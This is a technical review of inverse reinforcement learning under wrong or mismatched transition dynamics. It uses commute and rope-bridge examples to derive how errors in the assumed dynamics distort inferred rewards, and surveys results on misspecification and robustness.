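# Inverse reinforcement learning when the environment's dynamics are unknown or the demonstrator has them wrong

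## What inverse reinforcement learning infers and which dynamics it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score for each step of a task, and searches for behaviour that maximises the total. IRL instead starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Engineers use it where a goal is easier to show than to write down, and economists use a closely related method to study preferences. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is in Google Maps. A team fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

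Behaviour depends on what people expect their actions to lead to, as well as on what they want. A driver who avoids a bridge may dislike bridges, or may expect a traffic jam there. Most IRL methods assume that the learner (the analyst or system that infers the reward) knows how actions change the environment, and that the demonstrator (the person or agent whose behaviour the learner observes) plans with the same knowledge. Either assumption can be false, and the consequences depend on where the method uses that knowledge in its calculation.

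### A commute as a decision process

Suppose a commuter drives to work each morning. She can cross a bridge, which is quick unless there is a jam, or take a ring road, which is slower but never jams. She cannot tell before she leaves whether the bridge is clear.

Her situation at any moment is a *state* $s$, and she can be at home, in the jam or at work. In each state she takes an *action* $a$. At home she picks the bridge or the ring road; in the jam she can only wait. The *dynamics*, or transition model, give the probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ measures how much she likes or dislikes taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose it is −1 for setting out over the bridge, −2 for the ring road, −4 for sitting in the jam and 0 once she is at work. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, here 0.9, makes later rewards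 count for less by giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $\gamma^t$. States, actions, dynamics, reward and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time under uncertainty.

A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A *demonstration* is one recorded run of states and actions, such as one morning's drive. The learner's data set $D$ might hold several months of demonstrations, but it contains no rewards, so the learner must infer them.

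### From a reward to the probability of a choice

Real commuters do not take the same road every day, so a model in which the best action always wins would rule out most data sets at once. The usual remedy is a *soft-optimal* policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. Three equations define it:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_B(s'|s,a)\, V(s')$$

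$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')} = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting soft-optimally afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before choosing an action. $P_B$ is the demonstrator's own transition model, which she uses to plan. The equations for $Q$ and $V$ are called the *soft Bellman equations* because they use the logarithm of a sum of exponentials in place of the maximum that a perfect optimiser would use. This soft value is never below the maximum and, as Kang (2026) notes in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions.

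$Q$ and $V$ are defined in terms of each other, so one generally solves for them by guessing $Q$, computing $V$ from it, using $V$ to update $Q$, and repeating. Kang proves that each round shrinks the largest error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The process therefore converges to the same answer from any starting guess, so a given reward, discount factor and transition model determine exactly one soft-optimal policy.

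In the commute example, being at work has value 0 and being in the jam has value −4. If the commuter expects a jam on one morning in ten, the value of the bridge is −1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (−4) = −1.36, against −2 for the ring road, and she takes the bridge on about 65 percent of mornings. If she expects a jam on half of mornings, the value of the bridge falls to −2.8 and she takes it on about 31 percent of mornings, even though her tastes are the same.

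The learner works backwards from the record. The probability of the whole data set is

$$\Pr(D) = \prod_{\tau \in D} \Pr(s_0) \prod_{t} \pi(a_t|s_t)\; P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

where $\tau$ is one demonstration, $s_0$ its starting state, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$. This is the *likelihood* of the demonstrations. The simplest way to infer a reward is to pick the one that makes it (or, for convenience, its logarithm) as large as possible.

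That product contains two different transition models, which Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) distinguish with unusual care in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*. The policy factor depends on the reward and on the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics, whereas the next-state factor depends only on the true dynamics. If one keeps the two models separate, the next-state factor is the same for every candidate reward and drops out of the comparison, so only the choices provide evidence about the reward. Economists call the remaining product of choice probabilities the *partial likelihood* and maximise it.

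### Four transition models

Most of the IRL literature writes one symbol for the dynamics. Four separate objects hide behind it.

| Model | What it describes | Where it enters | Chance of a jam on the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dynamics, $P$ | How the demonstrator's environment really responds | Generates the next states in the record | 0.5 |
| Believed dynamics, $P_B$ | What the demonstrator plans on | Shapes $Q$, and so generates the choices | 0.1 |
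| Assumed dynamics, $P_L$ | What the learner attributes to the demonstrator | Takes the place of $P_B$ when the learner computes $Q$ for a candidate reward | 0.5, if the learner copies it from traffic records |
| Target dynamics, $P_T$ | The conditions under which someone will use the inferred reward | Governs planning with that reward | 0.2, once the city has widened the bridge |

The standard assumption is that all four are equal. It breaks in different places for different reasons.

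Suppose the commuter knows the road well, so that $P_B = P$, but the learner has no traffic records. Then $P_L$ may differ from both, but more data about the road can correct it.

Suppose instead that the commuter is wrong about the jams, as in the table, so that $P_B \neq P$. A learner with accurate traffic records sets $P_L$ to the true value, 0.5, and misreads her tastes as a result. It predicts that someone with her tastes would take the bridge on 31 mornings in a hundred, but she takes it on 65, so it infers a fondness for the bridge that she does not have. Inferring the reward correctly requires $P_L = P_B$, whether or not $P_L$ matches reality, so a learner who shared the commuter's mistake would read her tastes correctly. If the learner knows neither her tastes nor her beliefs, it must estimate $P_L$ along with the reward, and choices alone are not in general enough to separate the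 two.

The remaining equality concerns later use of the reward. A reward is supposed to transfer to new dynamics better than a policy does. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that even a small change in the noise of the transitions is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward stays valid. This is right for the commuter's true reward. When the city widens the bridge, so that $P_T$ differs from $P$, she still dislikes sitting in traffic even though her habits are out of date.

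However, the learner may infer a reward other than the true one because of *reward shaping*. Shaping takes any function $h$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward $r(s,a)$ with $r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$. The new reward produces the same policy as the old one under the dynamics $P$ used in the formula, but in general a different policy under any other dynamics. So a learner can fit the demonstrations perfectly with a shaped reward and still make wrong predictions under $P_T$.

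### How known dynamics became the default

The assumption dates back to 1998, when Stuart Russell first posed the problem and listed a model of the environment among the things the learner is given, along with measurements of the agent's behaviour and sensory inputs.

Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its first mathematical treatment. Their demonstrator is perfectly optimal, and their central result describes every reward that would make the observed policy optimal. Write $a_1$ for the action that the demonstrator takes in each state, $r$ for a list of rewards with one entry per state, and $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. Then $a_1$ is optimal everywhere exactly when, for every other action $a$,

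$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)\,(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}\, r \ge 0.$$

The expression $(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} r$ (with $I$ the identity matrix) is the long-run value of each state under the observed policy. The condition therefore compares the average value of the states that $a_1$ leads to with the average value of the states that $a$ leads to, as the derivation in Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, makes clear. Apart from the reward and the discount factor, everything in the inequality is a transition probability, and changing these probabilities changes which rewards satisfy it. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, as do a great many others. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* takes the dynamics as given, treats this degeneracy as the key issue, and offers heuristics for choosing among the rewards that qualify.

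Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning (2004) also takes the dynamics as given. It looks for a policy that does as well as the expert's, without necessarily recovering the exact reward. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), its first assumption is that the learner knows the dynamics and the discount factor well enough to solve the decision process once it has a reward.

Bayesian methods relaxed the requirement that the demonstrator behave perfectly. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) put a prior probability on rewards and updated it on the demonstrator's choices. It made the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ proportional to $\exp(\alpha Q^*(s,a))$, where $Q^*$ is the value of the action to a perfect optimiser and $\alpha$ expresses confidence in the demonstrator's ability to pick good actions. This model allows for occasional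 slips, but it fits poorly when someone chooses carefully using a wrong estimate of the dynamics, because it treats her systematic errors as random noise. Ramachandran and Amir tested the method on deliberately imperfect simulated demonstrators, including one that stopped learning just short of the optimal policy and another that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The method still took the transition function as an input.

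*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes each step of a drive by measurable features, such as minutes spent or tolls paid, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. Many patterns of behaviour reproduce the demonstrator's feature totals, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds the fewest assumptions to the data. In this version, the entropy includes the randomness of the environment as well as that of the choices, which, as Rawat and Rust explain, biases the model towards risk-seeking wherever outcomes are uncertain. A 2010 version uses *causal* entropy, which includes only the randomness of the choices, and its solution is the soft-optimal policy given above.

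The 2010 algorithm uses a transition model twice in every round. A backward pass solves the soft Bellman equations for the current feature weights. A forward pass works out which states the resulting policy would visit, and the algorithm adjusts the weights by the difference between the demonstrator's feature totals and the predicted totals. In the table's notation, the backward pass should use $P_B$ because it reconstructs the demonstrator's planning, and the forward pass should use $P$ because the demonstrator's totals came from the real road. The standard algorithm uses one model for both passes, which is harmless as long as the four models agree.

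Some researchers tried to do without known dynamics. *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, for instance, extends the earlier probabilistic methods to cases where the learner doesn't know the dynamics. But in 2016 Herman and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had studied how robust IRL is to a wrong transition model, even though Ramachandran and Amir had pointed to the problem in 2007.

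### Rational expectations, the economists' version

Economists had arrived at much the same model earlier, in work on *dynamic discrete choice* that goes back to John Rust in the 1980s. In their model, a person always picks the best option, and her choices look random only because each option carries a bonus or penalty, called a shock, that the analyst cannot see. For example, our commuter might take the ring road on Tuesday because she has a parcel to drop off nearby. In the maximum-entropy model, she instead gets a small reward for keeping her choices varied. Kang proves that the two models are equivalent when the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution with matching scale and a mean of zero. Both then give the same $Q$, the same policy and the same distribution of trajectories, so records of states, actions and next states cannot be used to distinguish them.

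The economists called the equality $P_B = P$ *rational expectations*. It means that people's subjective beliefs about what follows from their actions match the actual probabilities. Rawat and Rust call it "a strong identifying assumption", which fairly describes both its appeal and its drawback. With enough data, the analyst can estimate the real transition probabilities from the observed next states, without further theory, and then treat them as the beliefs behind the choices. The demonstrations then supply both the choices and the beliefs, so the analyst doesn't have to ask the commuter what she expected.

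Another reason to fix the dynamics in advance was computational. The learner has to solve the demonstrator's planning problem again for every reward it tries, and this is already the slow part. With the classical method, the work in each step of the solution grows with the cube of the number of states. Fixing the dynamics keeps the search small. In a problem with 100 states and 4 actions, a full table of rewards has 400 entries, while a full table of transition probabilities has 40,000. Economists also found a way to avoid solving the planning problem again for each trial set of weights when the dynamics are fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of features. They estimate the choice probabilities directly from the data and solve a few linear systems once, at the start.

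The best argument that people really hold such expectations is that they learn from experience. A commuter who expects a traffic jam one morning in ten but meets one every other morning will presumably revise her estimate. This argument is much weaker when people act rarely, get little feedback, or are new to the environment.

A *model-free* method estimates $Q$ directly from the observed next states, without estimating transition probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that such methods still implicitly assume rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs match the actual dynamics, and that this assumption "may be dubious". If the record shows a jam on half of the mornings when the commuter took the bridge, a model-free method values the bridge as if she expected a jam half the time, whatever she actually expected when she set out.

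## How a wrong model of the dynamics becomes a wrong reward

The learner adjusts the reward until its predictions match the demonstrator's choices. If the mismatch arose because the learner was wrong about what the demonstrator expects her actions to do, the adjusted reward wrongly explains it by her preferences. A single decision is enough to show the arithmetic, and the same calculation gives a formula for any Markov decision process.

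### A traveller who seems to like falling

A traveller must cross a gorge by road or by rope bridge. The road always gets her across and is worth 8 to her. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10, and falling is worth an unknown amount $x$. The learner knows the 8 and the 10 from her other trips and wants to find $x$. The problem has only one step, so there is no discounting.

The learner sees her take the bridge on 73 percent of trips. Under a soft-optimal policy, the ratio of the probabilities of two choices is the exponential of the difference between the choices' values. The difference here is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, which is nearly 1, so the bridge must be worth 9 to her.

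She believes that the bridge holds with probability 0.95. Her true reward therefore satisfies

$$0.95 \times 10 + 0.05\,x = 9, \qquad x = -10.$$

In fact the bridge holds only 80 percent of the time. A learner that has the correct figure, and assumes that she has it too, solves a different equation:

$$0.80 \times 10 + 0.20\,x = 9, \qquad x = +5.$$

The algorithm infers that the demonstrator likes falling. This inference is sound if she knew she would fall on one trip in five, since someone who knew that and usually crossed anyway could hardly mind falling.

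The problem starts when the learner chooses a route for her, because it values the bridge at 9 and takes it. By her true reward and the real odds, the bridge is worth 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × (−10) = 6, which is 2 less than the road. If she had known the odds, she would have taken the bridge on only about 12 percent of trips.

### A bonus for using the bridge

Suppose instead that the learner already knows that a fall is worth −10 to her. With the chance of a safe crossing fixed at 0.80, it calculates that the bridge should be worth 6 to her, but her choices imply 9. If the reward may depend on both the action and the outcome, the learner can explain the difference by adding a bonus of 3 for using the bridge, as if she enjoyed crossing it.

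The table shows what the learner infers in each version of the problem as its assumption about her beliefs changes. Her choices are the same in every row.

| Chance of a safe crossing that the learner attributes to her | Inferred worth of a fall, if unknown | Inferred bonus for the bridge, if a fall is worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −90 | −0.8 |
| 0.95 (her actual belief) | −10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
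| 0.80 (the real chance) | +5 | 3 |

The values in the middle column vary much more than those in the last. In the middle column, the learner can explain a gap only by changing the worth of a fall. At 0.80 the gap is 3 and the learner assumes a fall on one crossing in five, so the inferred worth rises by 3/0.20 = 15. At 0.99 the gap is only −0.8, but the learner assumes a fall on one crossing in a hundred, so the inferred worth drops by 0.8/0.01 = 80. The inferred worth of a rare disaster is therefore very sensitive to the probability that the learner assumes the demonstrator assigns to it.

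*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes an error similar to the bridge bonus. A person watches pairs of short clips of a robot on a grid and says which she prefers. She wants the robot to reach a treasure quickly, and she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. She therefore prefers the clip in which it moves left. A learner that models the grid correctly, but treats her preferences as accurate judgements of how good each move was, infers a large reward on the left.

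In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) let the reward depend only on the state. They argue that how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so a learner should not try to recover a reward for the action itself. This restriction would rule out the bonus of 3 in our example, but if the worth of a fall is not fixed in advance, the learner returns to $x = +5$, which is no improvement.

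Cases like this are common outside gridworlds. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on misspecified IRL, describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes she knew it was closed would infer that she wanted a walk rather than a drink. They also mention someone who takes a drug that is widely known not to work. She may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

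### The general formula

The soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log \pi(a|s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Substituting the definition of $Q$ and rearranging gives the demonstrator's true reward:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_B(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the converse. For any policy that gives every action nonzero probability, any transition model, and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy soft-optimal with $v$ as its value function. Substituting $v$ for $V$ above gives that reward. The demonstrator's choices do not determine $v$, which has the same role as the state potential in reward shaping.

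The learner does this calculation with its assumed dynamics $P_L$. Suppose it happens to use the right potential, $v = V$. It then infers

$$r_L(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P_L(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

The first two terms are the same in both equations, so subtracting one from the other leaves

$$r_L(s,a) - r(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P_B(s'|s,a) - P_L(s'|s,a)\big)\,V(s').$$

The error in the inferred reward is the discounted difference between the value of the future the demonstrator expects and the value of the future the learner thinks she expects, both calculated with her own values. For the bridge, with no discounting, it is 0.15 × 10 + (−0.15) × (−10) = 3, the bonus found above. The commuter of the previous section expected a jam on one morning in ten, but the real figure was one in two. The error for her is 0.9 × (0.1 − 0.5) × (−4) = 1.44, which is the size of the fondness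 for the bridge that the learner wrongly attributed to her.

The formula does not contain the real dynamics $P$, so a learner who shared the commuter's mistaken model of them would have inferred her preferences correctly.

If the learner uses some other potential, its answer changes by a shaping term calculated under $P_L$. The traveller's two wrong rewards differ by such a term. Shaping the reward that has the bonus of 3, with a potential of −15 for the fallen state, raises the worth of a fall from −10 to +5. It also lowers the reward for using the bridge by 0.20 × 15 = 3, which cancels the bonus. The learner cannot use her choices to distinguish the two rewards.

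### How large the error can be

The *total-variation distance* between two probability distributions is the amount of probability one would have to move to turn one into the other. For the two views of the bridge it is 0.15, because that much probability moves from a safe crossing to a fall. Moving an amount $d$ of probability changes an expected value by at most $d$ times the difference in value between the best and worst states, so the error in the inferred reward is at most $\gamma d\,(\max V - \min V)$. In the bridge example, the error equals this bound, 0.15 × 20 = 3.

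The remaining step is to limit the gap in $V$. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let every state offer the same number of actions, $n$. No state can be worth more than receiving $r_{\max}$ forever, plus the $\log n$ that the soft value adds at each step, which comes to $(r_{\max} + \log n)/(1-\gamma)$. Nor can any state be worth less than $(r_{\min} + \log n)/(1-\gamma)$. The $\log n$ terms cancel, and so

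$$|r_L(s,a) - r(s,a)| \;\le\; \frac{\gamma\, d\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where $d$ is now the largest total-variation distance between $P_B$ and $P_L$ over all states and actions. If some states offer more actions than others, the logarithms no longer cancel, and one has to add $\log(n_{\max}/n_{\min})$ to the reward range.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a distance of 0.01, the bound is 0.99 times the reward range, so a mistake this small about the demonstrator's beliefs can produce an error almost as large as the difference between the best and worst rewards for a single step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same mistake produces an error of at most 0.09 times the range.

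The error reaches the bound when the misjudged probability decides between two permanent outcomes, one with the best reward at every step and the other with the worst. Most mistakes cause smaller errors. In the commute, the formula for the bound gives 0.9 × 0.4 × 4 / 0.1 = 14.4, even before allowing for the unequal numbers of actions. The actual error is a tenth of that, because a jam lasts one step before the commuter reaches work. A mistake that only moves probability between states of equal value does no harm.

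Whether an error of a given size changes the best course of action is a separate question, and the published theorems on it set strict requirements. For example, the 2022 paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that many standard models of behaviour are not robust to any error in the transition function if the inferred reward must have exactly the right optimal policies.

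In practice, a learner's wrong model sometimes does little harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested several simulated biased demonstrators, including overconfident and underconfident ones who planned with altered transition probabilities. In some tests without random noise in the demonstrators' choices, a learner that assumed optimal behaviour did better than one that tried to learn the bias. The paper's proposed explanation is that a demonstrator who ends up at the most rewarding location shows the learner where it is, even if her planning was biased.

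### Who is mistaken

As with the commuter, either the learner or the demonstrator may be wrong about the environment. We call the mistake *learner error* if only the learner is wrong and *demonstrator error* if only the demonstrator is. The same numbers produce the same wrong reward in both cases, but the two errors need different remedies.

For learner error, suppose the bridge really holds 95 percent of the time. The traveller knows this, but the learner relies on an old inspection report that puts the figure at 80 percent, so it still infers $x = +5$. Here the record of her trips reveals the mistake, because about 95 of every 100 crossings succeed rather than the 80 the learner expected. As the learner updates its estimate towards 95 percent, the inferred worth of a fall moves towards −10.

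Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of error for an optimal expert and a task with a fixed number of steps. In their illustration, an expert recommends one of four paths leading to different objects. She may like the treasure best and still recommend another path because the treasure is hard to reach, so a learner that knows nothing about the paths can't infer her preferences from her advice. Their bound on the reward error has one part for mistakes about the expert's policy and another for mistakes about the transitions, with each transition error weighted by the value of the state it concerns. Both parts shrink as the learner collects data. The uncertainty about the reward for an action in a given state is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times the learner has observed that action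 there, so four times the data roughly halves it.

In the original example, the demonstrator is wrong about the dynamics. The bridge holds 80 percent of the time, but the traveller believes it holds 95 percent of the time. More data about the bridge doesn't help, because each recorded crossing makes the learner more confident in the 80 percent figure, and therefore more confident in its false conclusion that she likes falling. The recorded outcomes don't reveal the mistake, because the learner's model of the bridge is correct. The learner needs evidence about her beliefs, such as her choices in a task whose reward it already knows.

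We have good reason to expect people to make such mistakes. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites research on the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate how far they control random events. The paper models this by raising each real transition probability to a power and rescaling the results to sum to 1, which makes likely outcomes seem more certain. A power slightly above 2 turns the bridge's real probability of 0.80 into the traveller's estimate of 0.95.

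Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, compared the two choices of assumed dynamics. They simulated a demonstrator who navigated a grid almost optimally according to a mistaken model of how her moves worked. Maximum causal entropy IRL failed to recover her reward when it assumed she knew the real dynamics. The same algorithm recovered accurate rewards when it used an estimate of her own model, fitted to her behaviour on other tasks. They also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with small thrusters. The players often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity, and a model with a slower game speed explained their actions better than the real physics did.

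A demonstrator's mistake can even be useful to a learner that knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational walker avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so her behaviour does not show which one she prefers. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

The two kinds of error also have different consequences when the learner acts on the reward it inferred. If the bridge really holds 95 percent of the time, the learner with the outdated report values it at 9 and takes it, and 9 is also its value under the traveller's true reward. The learner's wrong dynamics and wrong reward cancel out, at least until it corrects one without the other. When the traveller is the one who has the dynamics wrong, the errors also cancel in the sense that the learner reproduces her valuation of 9, but that valuation was mistaken.

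### Why copying can succeed when the inferred reward is wrong

A learner that only has to predict the traveller can count how often she takes the bridge and copy that rate, 73 percent. This method, called *behavioural cloning*, needs no transition model, so no mistake about the dynamics can affect it.

An IRL learner with the wrong dynamics predicts her equally well, because it chose its reward so that planning with $P_L$ would reproduce the observed policy. A fall worth −10 with a believed 0.95 chance of crossing safely, and a fall worth +5 with a believed 0.80 chance, both predict that she takes the bridge on 73 percent of trips. Testing the learner on any number of new trips over the same bridge will therefore not reveal the error.

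Selecting models by how well they predict can favour the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts her actions correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 percent, but small errors about how the task leads to the goal could bring its accuracy below 99 percent.

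Copying the traveller accurately also doesn't guarantee good results for her. When the bridge holds 80 percent of the time, a copier takes it on 73 percent of trips and earns an average of 0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 8 = 6.54 by her true reward, less than the 8 she would get from always taking the road. The copier still does better than a learner that infers $x = +5$ and always picks the option with the highest estimated value, which earns 6, because the copier takes the road as often as she did.

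The argument for inferring a reward is that it should survive a change of conditions better than a policy does. Cao and colleagues support this with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of models fitted to past behaviour. A reward distorted by a wrong model of the dynamics loses much of that advantage.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that fits the demonstrator's choices without explaining them. The reward is $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$, the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$. The soft value of every state is then zero, and the transition probabilities drop out of the planning problem. This reward reproduces the traveller's choices perfectly under any assumed dynamics, but a planner using it would still take the bridge on 73 percent of trips after the bridge had collapsed.

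## How much small errors in the assumed dynamics can matter

No learner has an exactly correct model of a person, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward gets worse as the model becomes less accurate. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that wrong assumptions are manageable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour still yields a mostly accurate reward, but that the problem may be insurmountable in practice if a slight error can produce a badly wrong reward.

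Some published theorems imply that small errors in the assumed dynamics can matter a lot, and others imply that they matter little. The theorems use different measures of the error in a reward, and some cover every reward a person could have, while others cover only rewards that meet certain conditions. The formula in the previous section shows that, with the right potential, the error in each reward is at most proportional to the error in the dynamics. But the learner can't observe the right potential, and the formula doesn't establish whether a given error changes the best course of action.

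### Measuring the error in a reward

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, treats a model of behaviour as a rule that turns a reward into a policy, such as "soft-optimal under dynamics $P_L$ with discount factor 0.9". The demonstrator has a true reward $R$ and follows some rule $g$. The learner assumes a rule $f$ and, given unlimited data, settles on a reward $R'$ for which $f(R') = g(R)$. The learner's rule is robust if $R'$ is always equivalent to $R$. The paper considers two kinds of equivalence, having the same optimal policies and ranking all policies in the same order.

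This definition treats a tiny error and a huge one alike. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore replace equivalence with a distance. They call $f$ *ε-robust* to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε;
- whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is again at most ε, so the learner would also do well if its assumption were correct;
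- $f$ can produce every policy that $g$ can produce;
- $f$ and $g$ really do differ.

The result then depends on the distance used to compare rewards. Euclidean distance between two tables of rewards is a poor choice. Doubling every reward can move the table a long way without changing any decision, while a reward close to zero everywhere is very near its own negative, which ranks all policies in the opposite order.

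Skalse and Abate instead use a *STARC* distance between two rewards. The first step replaces each reward with the smallest reward that differs from it only by shaping or by *redistribution*, which changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. The second step scales each result to length 1, and the third takes half the Euclidean distance between them. The STARC distance lies between 0 and 1, and it is 0 exactly when the two original rewards rank all policies in the same order under the chosen dynamics and discount factor.

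The traveller at the gorge chooses once between two routes. For her, the distance between two rewards is 0 if the same route is best under both and 1 if different routes are best.

### Why the worst case allows no error at all

Even a small error in the assumed transition function can remove the guarantee that the learner will infer a reward with the right optimal policies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves this for a learner who is right about the kind of rule the demonstrator follows, but assumes that she plans with $P_L$ when she actually plans with $P_B$. The guarantee then holds only if $P_L = P_B$, whichever dynamics one uses to judge which policies are optimal. The proof assumes that the demonstrator's policy stays the same when rewards are redistributed across next states without changing the expected reward under the dynamics in the rule, which is true of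 all the standard models.

By contrast, a learner that assumes a soft-optimal policy can be wrong about how random the demonstrator's choices are and still rank all policies correctly. The same paper shows that a wrong discount factor is as damaging as wrong dynamics, except where actions don't affect the next state. Skalse and Abate found the discounting result more surprising, because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

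Comparing two travellers shows why the theorem holds. Both believe that the bridge holds with probability 0.95. For the first, as before, a safe crossing is worth 10 and a fall −10. The second is a thrill-seeker for whom either outcome is worth 9. Both expect the bridge to be worth 9 and the road 8, so both take the bridge on 73 percent of trips. But if the bridge really holds 80 percent of the time, it is worth 6 to the first traveller and 9 to the second, so the first should take the road and the second should take the bridge. A learner that sees only their identical choices must be wrong about at least one traveller.

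The same trick works for any two different distributions over next states. Write $p$ for the distribution that the demonstrator expects after some action, and $q$ for the distribution under which someone will judge the reward. Change the reward for each outcome by

$$\delta = q - \frac{p \cdot q}{p \cdot p}\,p.$$

The average of $\delta$ under $p$ is zero, so the change doesn't affect her behaviour. Its average under $q$ is positive whenever $p$ and $q$ differ. Adding a large enough multiple of $\delta$ therefore makes the action the best one in that state, and subtracting a large enough multiple makes it worse than the alternatives.

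This argument covers demonstrator error. It applies even when the learner knows the demonstrator's beliefs exactly, so part of the effect the theorem describes comes from ambiguity in her behaviour rather than from a wrong assumption.

A learner's error about the dynamics can mislead in the same way. The learner with the outdated inspection report, which assumes the bridge holds 80 percent of the time when it holds 95 percent, could explain her behaviour with a reward of 0 for a safe crossing and 45 for a fall. The bridge's expected reward would then be 0.80 × 0 + 0.20 × 45 = 9. Under the real odds, it would be only 2.25, which makes the road look better, although the bridge is the better choice for her.

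The construction also shows that even a tiny error can fail the distance test. Suppose the road is worth 0. One traveller gets −1 from a safe crossing and +19 from a fall, while another gets +1 and −19. If both believe that the probability of a safe crossing is 0.95, the bridge averages 0 for each of them, so each takes it half the time. If the real probability is 0.949, the bridge is worth +0.02 to the first and −0.02 to the second. Their rewards then rank the routes in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1, and any single reward the learner returns must be at least 0.5 away from one of them. The same reasoning works for any nonzero difference in the dynamics, so no learner with the wrong transition function is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5.

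That agrees with Skalse and Abate's general conclusion that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. But the traveller who takes the wrong route in this example loses only 0.02, on a scale where a fall is worth 19 or −19. The STARC distance does not reflect the size of the loss because it scales every reward to the same length.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves open the case where the two transition functions are nearly equal, though the inferred reward's optimal policies will presumably then be similar to the true ones. Its theorem may fail if the learner knows something about the reward in advance. For example, fixing a safe crossing at 10 rules out both the thrill-seeker and the reward of 0 and 45. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action rules out redistribution, but in a task with several steps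 the learner can still create the same problem by shaping.

### A small change to the human model that ruins the inference

In 2022, Hong and colleagues asked a narrower question about a learner that describes the reward by a list of parameters $\theta$ and fits them by maximum likelihood. They measure the reward error as the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true parameters, and the error in the human model by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average, over the demonstrator's choices, of the log ratio of each choice's probability under her real policy to its probability under the learner's model of that policy.

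Their first theorem shows that a very small error in the model of the human can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any data set, any model of the human and any tolerance, however small, there is a demonstrator whose policy stays within that tolerance of the model in every state and for every reward, yet the squared reward error is more than half the largest possible. Every recorded action is the demonstrator's most likely one, so the error doesn't come from a sample of unusual actions.

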